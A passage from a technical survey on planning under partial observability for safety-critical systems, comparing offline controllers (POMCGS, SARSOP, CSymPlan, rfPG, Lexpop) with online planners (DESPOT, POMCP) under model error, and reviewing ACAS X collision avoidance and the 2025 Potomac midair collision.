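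Ross and colleagues then varied the time per decision, from 0.1 to 10 seconds, and the preparation time, set at 15, 82 or 193 seconds, on a 10 × 10 grid with ten rocks, which has 102,401 states. More preparation made a very large difference when the planner had less than a second per decision, but the difference became insignificant with more time. An online planner with a short deadline therefore relies heavily on what its designers computed in advance, and a safety review should examine that computation too.

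The offline solver SARSOP matched DESPOT on an 11 × 11 grid with 247,808 states, but it ran out of memory on a 15 × 15 grid with 7.4 million states. DESPOT had a return of 18.64 on the larger grid with one second per decision.

None of these returns measures safety. The worst outcome in RockSample is sampling a worthless rock, and a policy can have a good average return even if it occasionally causes a disaster.

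### Monte-Carlo graph search

You, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, tried to extend offline planning to these larger tasks. Their program, POMCGS, simulates possible futures as POMCP does, but it does so before deployment and turns the search tree into a finite-state controller:

1. It creates one node for the initial belief, which it represents with 5,000 or 10,000 particles.
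2. It runs simulations from that node and chooses actions with the same kind of exploration bonus as POMCP.
3. When it first tries an action at a node, it simulates that action from many of the node's particles and groups the results by observation. Each group is a new belief.
4. If an existing node has a similar belief, POMCGS links to it. Otherwise it creates a new node.
5. It stops when its estimated upper and lower bounds on the controller's value are close enough, or when time runs out.

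Step 4 keeps the controller finite. POMCGS treats two beliefs as similar if the absolute differences between their probabilities sum to at most ξ across all states. The POMCGS experiments used a ξ of 0.1 for smaller tasks and 0.3 for larger ones.

This could be dangerous in safety-critical work. Suppose one belief gives no chance that a forklift is in the robot's corridor, and another gives a 5 per cent chance. The differences add up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so POMCGS may merge the two beliefs, and the robot will then act the same way in both cases. With ξ = 0.3, it may ignore a 15 per cent chance of a forklift. A lower ξ keeps more distinctions but takes longer to compute.

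The next table compares POMCGS with SARSOP and the best online planner on each task. The online planners had 3 seconds per decision. The ± figures are standard errors, and a dash means SARSOP could not run.

| Task | States | POMCGS's time limit | POMCGS | SARSOP | Best online planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 7 × 7 | 12,544 | 1 h | 21.13 ± 1.09 | 21.45 ± 0.08 | DESPOT, 21.08 ± 0.21 |
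| RockSample, 11 × 11 | 247,808 | 3 h | 19.24 ± 1.31 | 21.56 ± 0.12 | DESPOT, 20.55 ± 0.26 |
| RockSample, 15 × 15 | 7.4 million | 6 h | 16.28 ± 1.44 | – | DESPOT, 18.32 ± 0.29 |
| LightDark | Continuous | 1 h | 3.74 ± 0.06 | – | AdaOPS, 3.76 ± 0.10 |
| Cleaning robot, bump sensor | Continuous | 3 h | 0.31 ± 0.18 | – | POMCPOW, −0.41 ± 0.15 |
| Cleaning robot, laser sensor | Continuous | 3 h | 0.79 ± 0.12 | – | POMCPOW, 0.73 ± 0.10 |
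| Laser Tag | 5,830 | 3 h | −19.42 ± 0.15 | – | AdaOPS, −8.82 ± 0.21 |

POMCGS extends what offline planning can do. It produced a controller for the 15 × 15 grid, and with the bump sensor it did better than the only online planner that could run. You et al. describe its result on the 11 × 11 grid as near-optimal. Its average there is about 11 per cent below SARSOP's, but this difference could be due to chance, because there were only ten runs and the standard error is large.

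POMCGS clearly fails on Laser Tag, in which a robot chases a target using eight noisy distance readings. These readings give about 1.5 million possible observations, which POMCGS has to sort into a few groups in advance. On large tasks it used five groups per node. Each move has a reward of −1, so with the usual discount factor of 0.95, a robot that never catches the target has a return of −20. POMCGS's return of −19.42 means its robot almost never catches the target. An online planner can wait to see which reading occurs, so it doesn't need to prepare for every one.

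The finished controller can also have gaps, since the simulations may never visit some of its nodes. At these nodes, the machine repeats a single action chosen for its worst-case reward. You et al. suggest that an online planner could take over instead, but decisions would no longer take constant time. They also leave open whether POMCGS always converges to a good policy.

POMCGS estimates the value of its controller from 100,000 simulated runs, which does not verify the controller. An engineer could still try to verify the finished controller with a model checker if the task has an explicit model small enough to check.

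More computing time has not clearly improved the online planners' returns. DESPOT's return on the 15 × 15 grid was 18.64 with one second per decision in 2016 and 18.32 with three seconds on a newer computer in 2025. The two experiments may have used different implementations, so the comparison is rough.

### A phone that has to last the day

For a small battery-powered device, energy use can matter as much as decision time. Grześ and colleagues worked on LaCasa, a phone application for people with dementia who may get lost while walking. It uses the phone's sensors to estimate the risk and decides whether to prompt the person or call a caregiver. If the battery runs out, the person loses that help.

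The model has 2,880 states, six actions and 72 observations. The researchers ran several precomputed policies on a Nexus 4 phone, with the screen on, for three hours each. The table shows how long 1 per cent of the battery lasted at one decision per second. Grześ, Poupart and colleagues (2015) presented these battery figures under the same title as the earlier paper.

| What the phone ran | Minutes per 1% of battery |
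|---|---|
| Operating system only | 6.74 |
| Sensor readings and the same action every time | 5.82 |
| Finite-state controller, 87 nodes | 5.71 |
| Policy on a remote server | 5.52 |
| α-vectors and belief updates on the phone | 4.10 |
| The same in a compressed format | 3.91 |

At these rates, a full battery would last about nine and a half hours with the controller and just under seven with the α-vectors. The controller used so little energy that its measured use was indistinguishable from that of a program that always returns the same action. The remote server came close, but it needs a network connection, which a lost person may not have.

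Only the controller was fast enough to make eight decisions per second, which allows 0.125 seconds for each. The phone dates from 2012, and a current one would probably evaluate the α-vectors fast enough too. However, this policy had only 27 vectors, and many policies have hundreds or thousands, which take longer to evaluate.

The controller was almost as good as the policy that the planning program had found, with a value of 290.8 compared with 291.1. The upper limit for any policy was 292.6.

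Grześ and colleagues thought an online planner would need too much computation, so they didn't run one on the phone. The experiment therefore shows the resources needed to track a belief, and an online planner that tracks an exact belief would need more for its search.

### A robot arm with a one-millisecond deadline

Robot arms need much faster decisions. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) controls a seven-jointed Franka FR3 arm by consulting a stored table 1,000 times a second.

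CSymPlan divides the possible positions and velocities of the arm's hand into small cells. For each cell and each acceleration, it computes every cell the hand could reach next, given limits on disturbances and measurement error. It then works backwards from the goal to find the cells from which some choice of accelerations is certain to reach the goal without entering an unsafe cell. This resembles computing a winning region, which also ignores probabilities. The result is a table with an acceleration for each winning cell.

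In simulation, CSymPlan took 290 seconds to compute its table. Each step then took 0.05 milliseconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 0.08, against a deadline of 1 millisecond. A planner that samples possible motions at every step took 18 milliseconds, and a neural network trained to imitate an optimiser took 3.6. CSymPlan's times are well within the deadline, but the 95th percentile is not a worst case, since at 1,000 steps a second about 50 steps every second take longer than 0.08 milliseconds.

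CSymPlan avoids the hardest part of a POMDP by assuming that the arm can measure its hand's position and velocity to within a known error, so the latest measurement is enough to choose an action. The table has no memory nodes, so it could not guide the robot on the coloured grid, where several cells look identical. The experiment shows that a real arm can run a large safety table at full speed, but not that anyone can compute such a table for a task with a hidden state. The guarantee also covers only the hand, so the arm's elbow could still hit something.

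The table is valid for one arrangement of obstacles. CSymPlan also has an online mode for changing surroundings, which recomputes the winning cells during operation and divides the work among parallel processors. The arm follows a short queue of approved commands while it waits for new ones. If the queue runs out, the arm holds its position.

| Task on the real arm | Mean computing time | 95th percentile | Empty queues per trial | Goal reached |
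|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reaching | 65 ms | 150 ms | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Moving obstacle | 135 ms | 330 ms | 0.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Maze with moving walls | 260 ms | 680 ms | 1.7 | 8 of 10 |

An empty queue counts as a missed deadline, and missed deadlines became more common as the tasks got harder. The arm stopped safely in the three trials where it didn't reach the goal, and there were no safety violations in any of the 30 trials. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 10 per cent. Stopping is also an easier fallback for a fixed arm than for a moving vehicle.

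The arm also acted on out-of-date information. In the moving-obstacle task, the obstacle map was on average 70 milliseconds old when the computation began, and the computation took another 135 milliseconds. An obstacle moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 4 centimetres in that time, while the smallest gap between the hand and the obstacle averaged 5.1 centimetres. Narendra and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that move into the approved path before the next update.

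They also compared the online mode with other planners in 150 simulated trials.

| Method | Mean time | 95th percentile | Goal reached | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan, online mode | 155 ms | 430 ms | 94% | 0% |
| Path planner with a tracking controller | 210 ms | 460 ms | 74% | 9.3% |
| Optimiser with a short horizon | 38 ms | 74 ms | 91% | 3.3% |
| Sampling of possible motions | 22 ms | 31 ms | 88% | 5.3% |
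| Safety filter | 3.1 ms | 6.5 ms | 83% | 1.3% |
| Neural network | 1.4 ms | 2.2 ms | 86% | 6.0% |

The neural network was the fastest and had the second-highest violation rate, so a short decision time doesn't make a planner safe. CSymPlan's lead over the safety filter is less certain, because 1.3 per cent of 150 trials is only two violations.

Like CSymPlan, these methods don't search over beliefs, so their times can't be used to estimate a POMDP planner's. Parallel processors could speed up POMDP planners too. DESPOT is easier to parallelize than POMCP because it can simulate its scenarios separately, whereas each POMCP simulation chooses its actions using the results of earlier ones. Faster hardware lets a planner run more simulations before its deadline, but an engineer still has to establish the worst-case time and how good the chosen action is when the search stops.

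## Evidence on what happens when the model is wrong

If the model is wrong, the failure probability computed for a stored controller and an online planner's simulations are both wrong. For a stored controller, an engineer can at least calculate before deployment how large a model error it tolerates.

### How much error a certificate tolerates

On the coloured grid of Chakraborty and colleagues, the counting controller stays safe with probability p³, where p is the chance that a move succeeds, ignoring runs that stay safe despite a failed move. The safety probability must exceed 0.7, so the certificate fails once p drops below the cube root of 0.7, or about 0.888.

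| Chance that a move succeeds | Probability of staying safe | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.857 | Yes |
| 0.90 (the model) | 0.729 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.614 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.512 | No |

Lowering p from 0.90 to 0.85 lowers the safety probability by more than eleven percentage points, because the robot has to make three moves in a row without feedback. Longer sequences without feedback are more sensitive to p. If a task needs twenty such moves, the probability that all succeed is 0.82 with p = 0.99 and 0.67 with p = 0.98.

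Leaving a possible transition out of the model can do more damage than getting a probability wrong. Suppose the robot moves back and forth between the blue and grey cells. The model gives it no chance of sliding into a bad cell, but in reality one move in a thousand ends in one. The robot then has a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for a thousand steps, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

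*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong a sensor model can be before a given controller becomes unacceptable. The engineer sets the largest acceptable loss of value. A program then finds the largest δ for which the loss stays within that limit whenever each observation probability is off by at most δ. Increasing δ can never reduce the worst-case loss, so the program can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval.

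The answer also depends on whether the error stays the same throughout a run. In one example, a rover measures the size and texture of sand grains to decide whether a corridor is passable, because large, angular grains would trap it. A fixed tendency to read angular grains as smooth sends the rover into the corridor if it has read the size correctly, but keeps it out if it has also misread the size. If the error can change with the rover's history, it can do harm in both cases. Allowing for changing errors therefore gives a more cautious answer. It also takes only polynomial time to compute, while the method for fixed errors can take exponential time.

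The model error that reduced value by 5 per cent varied widely across three standard tasks. It was only 0.0031 in Tiger, where a person listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, 0.0268 in a task about when to feed a crying baby, and 0.1413 in a small version of RockSample. In that version of RockSample, even the largest possible error reduced value by only 35 per cent. The largest model had 16,385 states, and the analysis took about half an hour.

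The method covers only errors in the sensor model, so it wouldn't detect a wrong p on the coloured grid. It also assumes that observations with zero probability in the model never occur in reality.

### Where the probabilities come from

Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials each of the Fetch robot's movements and object tracking, and used the error rates directly as the model's probabilities.

By the 3/n rule, zero errors in 100 trials would leave an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the error rate. If the error rate in the model were set to zero and the true rate were 3 per cent, a twenty-step run would have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one event that has zero probability in the model.

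If the grid's value of 0.9 for p came from 100 trials with ten failures, p could be as low as about 0.836 at 95 per cent confidence, which gives a safety probability of 0.58. Establishing that p is above 0.888 would take about 1,700 trials with the same proportion of failures.

Some tasks need far more data than others. In the usual version of Tiger, the person hears the correct side 85 per cent of the time, and estimating that probability to within 0.0031 takes about 51,000 trials. For RockSample, 100 trials per probability would be roughly enough, since they give a margin of error of at most 0.1. An engineer can save a lot of work by calculating a controller's tolerance before deciding how many trials to run.

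Wang and colleagues attribute the detection errors to blocked views and badly arranged markers, so error rates measured in one room may not hold in a more cluttered one, no matter how many trials were run in the first.

### Shields built from recorded data

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, include the uncertainty of the estimates in a shield. Their program starts with recorded runs, a list of unsafe states and goal states, and a list of the transitions that can occur. If the data contain N uses of an action in a state, the program puts this margin around each estimated transition probability:

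η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N)

Here δ_T is the allowed chance that one interval misses the true probability. The program divides a total allowance δ among all the transitions, so all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The shield then allows an action only if the machine could still reach the goal safely with high enough probability, even under the least favourable transition probabilities within the intervals.

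The margins are wide when data are scarce. With δ = 0.1 and 100 possible transitions, 100 records of an action give a margin of 0.195, so an estimated probability of 0.9 becomes a range from 0.705 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.0195 takes 10,000 records.

The researchers added the shield to two existing methods that improve a policy using recorded data, and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when there was little data. On a Pacman task with 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

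The method assumes that the machine observes its true state. Otherwise, the records contain only observations, and the program can't count how often one state led to another. Like other shields with no memory, the shield doesn't limit the total risk of a run. If no action meets the safety threshold, the shield allows the actions that come closest.

### Controllers for a family of models

An engineer who doesn't trust a single model can list several and look for a controller that works in all of them. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, study finite families of POMDPs that share the same states, actions and observations. One member is the true model, but the machine isn't told which. A controller π is judged by its worst-case value over the family:

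J(π) = minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

where Vᵢ(π) is its value in model i. If the family for the coloured grid contains models with p = 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the counting controller's worst-case safety probability is 0.614.

In one example, a robot must cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three positions while a wind sometimes pushes it south. The robot can't see its own position, but it can detect whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller tuned to one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other positions. A two-node controller designed for all three positions has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting it.

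Their program, rfPG, finds such controllers by repeating two steps:

1. PAYNT finds the model in which the current controller does worst.
2. rfPG calculates how small changes to the controller's action and memory probabilities would affect its value in that model, and takes ten small steps in the direction that improves it.

PAYNT groups models in which an action has the same effect, so it doesn't have to check every model separately. Improving the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so rfPG keeps the best controller it has found. rfPG may miss the best possible controller, but the worst-case value it reports covers the whole family of models.

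On the largest family, with about 131,000 models of a power-management task, the best alternative to rfPG used SAYNT to solve a single model combining ten of them. It achieved only 64 per cent of rfPG's worst-case value. But using the whole family didn't always help. On an obstacle-avoidance task with 1,600 models, rfPG did better when it trained on ten of them than when it used them all, with an hour for each approach.

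Hudák and colleagues also made a robust version of Lexpop. After extracting each controller, it uses PAYNT to find the model in which that controller does worst, adds this model to the training set and retrains the network on the whole set. The table compares worst-case values after one hour, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. Higher values are better. The drone row gives the probability of reaching a target, and the other rows give total rewards.

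| Family | States per model, at most | Models | rfPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, larger | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
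| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

rfPG won on rover and obstacles, which have the fewest states but thousands of models. Lexpop had a huge lead on moving obstacles, a family of only 400 models. The size of each model therefore seems to matter more than the number of models, which makes sense because rfPG's gradient calculation has to go through every state.

That calculation was so slow on the drone and moving-obstacle families that the researchers had to limit rfPG to one memory node. Those two rows therefore compare Lexpop with controllers without memory, which may explain much of the gap. On the smaller avoid family, Lexpop had the better average, but rfPG had the best single run.

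A small memory also limited Lexpop. In a family of models, the controller's memory has to hold information about both its current state and which model it is in. On the larger avoid family, the extracted controller fell further behind the neural network as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of the SIG network whose memory could take continuous values instead of a few fixed ones. It performed as well as the original network, so the loss came from the limited memory rather than a failure to learn the network's behaviour. Adding nodes might recover some of the loss, but larger controllers take longer to check.

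The worst-case value holds only for the models in the family. If the family for the coloured grid stops at p = 0.85 and the true p is 0.82, the robot stays safe with probability 0.55 instead of the guaranteed 0.614. A robust controller's guarantee can also be weak. In the drone family, the worst-case probability of success is only 0.59.

### Whether online planners adapt better

An online planner can replan after a surprise and switch to a revised model without recomputing a whole policy, which helps when the surroundings change. But replanning with the same wrong model repeats the error.

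On the coloured grid, DESPOT chose the same actions as the counting controller for the first four grey observations. If the true p is 0.85, a robot that follows these choices reaches the last grey cell with probability 0.614, but its belief still assigns that cell a probability of 0.729 because the grey observations can't correct it. Once the robot is moving between the blue and grey cells, the colours show which moves worked, so it could estimate p, but by then it has already passed the dangerous part.

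When a machine receives an observation that its model rules out, Bayes' rule divides by zero, and a particle belief collapses because no simulated observation matches the real one. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) compares POMCP with policies computed by SARSOP, but it reports that POMCP received the true belief whenever its own collapsed after an unseen observation. A deployed machine would not have access to the true belief. Stored controllers can also fail in this case, because their tables may have no entry for the observation. A designer can give either the planner or the controller a default action, such as stopping, for such observations.

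*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse a planner that replans at every step performs when its model is wrong. In the paper's version of Frozen Lake, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.4. The planner's model overstates this probability by ρ in the cells next to holes, so at ρ = 0.6 the planner assumes that moves from those cells always go in the intended direction.

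One experiment compared an ordinary planner, Sparse Sampling, with a robust version. In the uncertain cells, the robust version plans as if a fraction ρ of the probability moved from the best sampled outcomes to complete failure. With 50 samples and ρ = 0.2, it gives the best ten a value of zero. The table gives average returns over 1,000 runs. With the true model, the ordinary planner's average return was 0.249.

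| Model error ρ | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

At the largest error, the ordinary planner lost about two thirds of its return, even though it saw its exact position and replanned after every move. The robust planner recovered only a small part of the loss. The researchers had also told it the size of the error and which cells were affected, information a real planner might lack. They acknowledge that estimating ρ is often difficult.

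Caution can also reduce performance when the model is nearly right. On CartPole, the planner's model left out extra noise in a narrow zone of the track. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when this noise was low and better when it was high.

More recent planners try to make this kind of caution computationally practical. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) adapts Monte Carlo tree search to uncertain transitions and rewards. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) notes that computing the exact worst-case value online is generally intractable. Its planner considers only the next states it has sampled and uses the probability of the unsampled ones to bound its error. Both papers study machines that observe their true state.

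A planner can also correct its model as it collects data. The method in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) adds each new run to its dataset and refines its POMDP. It performed about as well as an earlier method that had access to the hidden states during learning. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) combines particle beliefs with online model learning, and notes that analyses of planners such as POMCP take the model as given. Learning helps with later decisions, but the planner must still act on the uncorrected model while it collects the data.

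Offline synthesis has to compute a new controller before it can use a revised model. Checking whether the existing controller still meets the requirement in the revised model is usually much faster. An online planner can start using the revised model at its next decision, but without a new safety certificate.

None of these experiments compares a verified controller with an online planner under the same model error, so the claim that online planners adapt better remains untested. A direct test would build both from the same wrong model, run them in the same set of true models, and count accidents and execution-time failures. It could then give both the corrected model and also count any accidents that happen while the new controller is being computed.

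## Evidence from aircraft, vehicles and field robots

The best-documented precomputed policy for a safety-critical task is that of ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a family of systems that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The systems look up their advice in a table computed before the flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing ACAS X to succeed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. There is less evidence for online planners on real vehicles.

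### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it works out whether a climb or a descent would separate them more, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a collision in which one crew did not follow its advisory. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, on the instructions of an air traffic controller. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided.

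ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP whose state is always visible. The main state variables are the altitude difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they could collide and the advisory already in force. A realistic model may need as many as 10 million states. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and small penalties to alerting the pilot, reversing an advisory and demanding a faster climb or descent.

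Dynamic programming finds the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In a toy version, altitude is measured in whole levels, and being at the intruder's level at that moment carries a penalty of 1,000. Each step with an advisory adds a penalty of 10. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.6 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.2 each. A climb advisory raises it one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1 and not at all with probability 0.1. A descend advisory lowers it with the same probabilities. The table gives the expected total penalty for each choice, assuming the best choices afterwards.

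| Steps left | Levels above the intruder | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 600 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 10 | 810 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 | 28 | 11 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 29 |

The two-step rows use the lowest costs from the one-step rows. An aircraft one level above the intruder has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 + 0.2 × 0 = 28 if it gets no advisory. When the aircraft is two levels above, the cost of an alert is greater than the risk it removes, so the best choice is not to alert.

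Computing the actual table took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer in 2012, and the table occupied about 300 megabytes. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that there are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe. The computation avoids listing them by working backwards one step at a time.

On board, ACAS X still has to deal with noisy sensors. Once a second it takes new measurements, updates its belief b and chooses the advisory a with the lowest average cost

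Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the cost stored in the table. Suppose the toy aircraft has two steps left and is equally likely to be one level above or one level below the intruder. Climbing costs 11 in one case and 100 in the other, or 55.5 on average, and so does descending. Giving no advisory costs 28, so the system waits. If the belief shifts to 90 per cent above, climbing costs 19.9 on average and becomes the best choice. Engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised to find a similar delay in the ACAS X table, for aircraft at nearly the same altitude. The delay avoids committing the pilot to an advisory that the system would later have to reverse.

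This averaging, known as QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it places no value on the information an action would bring. That matters little here because the sensors report every second whatever the pilot does.

ACAS X partly combines the two approaches. All the planning happens before the flight, as in offline synthesis. During the flight, the aircraft tracks a belief, as an online planner does, and uses it to average the table's stored values. It doesn't search, so it can't run out of search time or fail to find an action. Because its belief can take infinitely many values, it isn't a finite-state controller, and a model checker can't simply combine the table and the aircraft into a finite Markov chain.

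### Results in simulated encounters

The developers tested ACAS X on four kinds of encounter:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS alerts
- random encounters from a statistical model of US airspace
- models of particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, with and without human error
- unlikely but difficult encounters, which engineers had also used to stress-test TCAS

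Kochenderfer and colleagues' main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46 per cent. They give the reduction as 47 per cent in one place and 54 per cent in another. The second figure is probably a slip, since ACAS X's risk ratio is 54 per cent of TCAS's.

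ACAS X also reduced the overall alert rate by 40 per cent. The table counts alerts during three procedures that account for most TCAS alerts in the United States, although aircraft following these procedures are normally a safe distance apart.

| Procedure | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight, 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Levelling off, 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
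| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The increase on parallel runways occurred because the model used to compute the table did not include parallel approaches. The developers had left them out because such approaches are dangerous only when someone makes a mistake. The developers can fix this kind of error by computing and uploading a new table, without changing any code on the aircraft.

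The advice also depends on how quickly the model assumes pilots respond. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the table gives no alert in the last five seconds, since an alert could no longer help. The full model allows for many response times, so a late alert can still be worthwhile.

The developers adjusted ACAS X over six rounds and ran each version through all four kinds of test. The published figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from encounters that the developers also used to tune the system.

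The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, with the new logic running on existing TCAS hardware. An FAA aircraft would fly preplanned encounters against other aircraft, some with TCAS and some with no collision avoidance. Such a test can show that the software works on an aircraft and that crews accept its alerts, but it can't measure the risk of a collision. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet transport of about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low takes 300 million flight hours without a collision.

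Simulation is the only practical way to collect that much experience. *ACAS X*, a project page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of virtual flight hours. That is enough to estimate very small probabilities, but their accuracy depends on how well the simulated pilots and encounters match real ones.

### Proofs about the advice

It is not feasible to prove directly that the whole ACAS X table is safe. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions (the blocks between neighbouring stored values), which produce at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead prove which advisories are safe in a given encounter and then compare the table with the result.

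The effect of a single climb advisory is simple to calculate. Suppose an intruder is at the same altitude and 20 seconds away, and the pilot responds to the advisory after five seconds. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of g until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, then holds that rate. It gains about 336 feet before the two aircraft pass, far more than the 100 feet of vertical separation that usually defines a near mid-air collision. If the intruder is only ten seconds away, the aircraft gains about 86 feet, so the same advisory is no longer safe.

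*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main theorem, that the aircraft never collide if an encounter begins with a safe advisory and every new advisory passes the same safety test. The theorem covers continuous motion and any number of advisories, but it relies on assumptions such as a known pilot reaction time. Like a winning region, it does not account for probability.

The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives an explicit description of the safe region automatically from the aircraft's path. The 2021 proof allows the two pilots to make independent decisions, so its result doesn't depend on the intruder flying a path fixed in advance.

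In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared the table with the safe regions and found cases where the advice of the version then in development conflicted with their safety theorem. Such a conflict isn't always a defect, because the table minimises an average cost and so may accept a very small risk to avoid a needless alert, and because in some encounters no advisory is certain to work. But each conflict gives the developers a specific encounter to examine, unlike a risk ratio averaged over thousands of encounters.

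Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, instead used model checking to evaluate the system's safety and operational suitability. Model checking can compute a probability that covers a whole encounter, but the finite model must represent the sensors and tracking software as well as the table.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

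The version for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, so it needs a much larger table. An early table took more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values in about a thousandth of the space.

The saving raises a new safety question because the networks only approximate the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a program called Reluplex to check them and used it to examine 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 internal units and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft.

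If a unit's input is positive, the unit is active and passes the input on; otherwise it outputs zero. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network is a linear function that standard methods can analyse. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by treating a unit's two cases separately only when necessary.

Reluplex could prove statements about infinitely many inputs at once, such as that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder within a certain range is directly ahead and approaching. It also found that one network violated a required property. With a large vertical separation and a weak left turn already in force, the network should have advised either continuing the turn or "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it advised neither.

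These proofs cover one decision at a time. They don't give the probability that an aircraft following the networks for a whole encounter will avoid a collision, so the networks are not verified controllers in the sense used for CPLUS or Lexpop.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The jet carried TCAS, which can issue traffic advisories to warn the crew that another aircraft is near and resolution advisories to tell them to climb or descend. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent to avoid needless alerts near airports.

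The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined whether ACAS X would have helped. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each set of equipment, varying the sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories, as their training requires, and followed resolution advisories after five seconds. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xr is a version for helicopters.

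| Equipment | Change to the jet's altitude limit | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet | Lowered to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | None | None, since it issues no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Lowered to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet | None | More than 50% |

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, ACAS Xa with its standard settings would only have given the traffic advisory earlier, by eight seconds according to Wagner (2026). Its better table made no further difference while a separate rule suppressed the table's advice. Lowering the altitude limit for the old system removed about two thirds of the risk, and adding the ACAS Xa table removed most of what remained.

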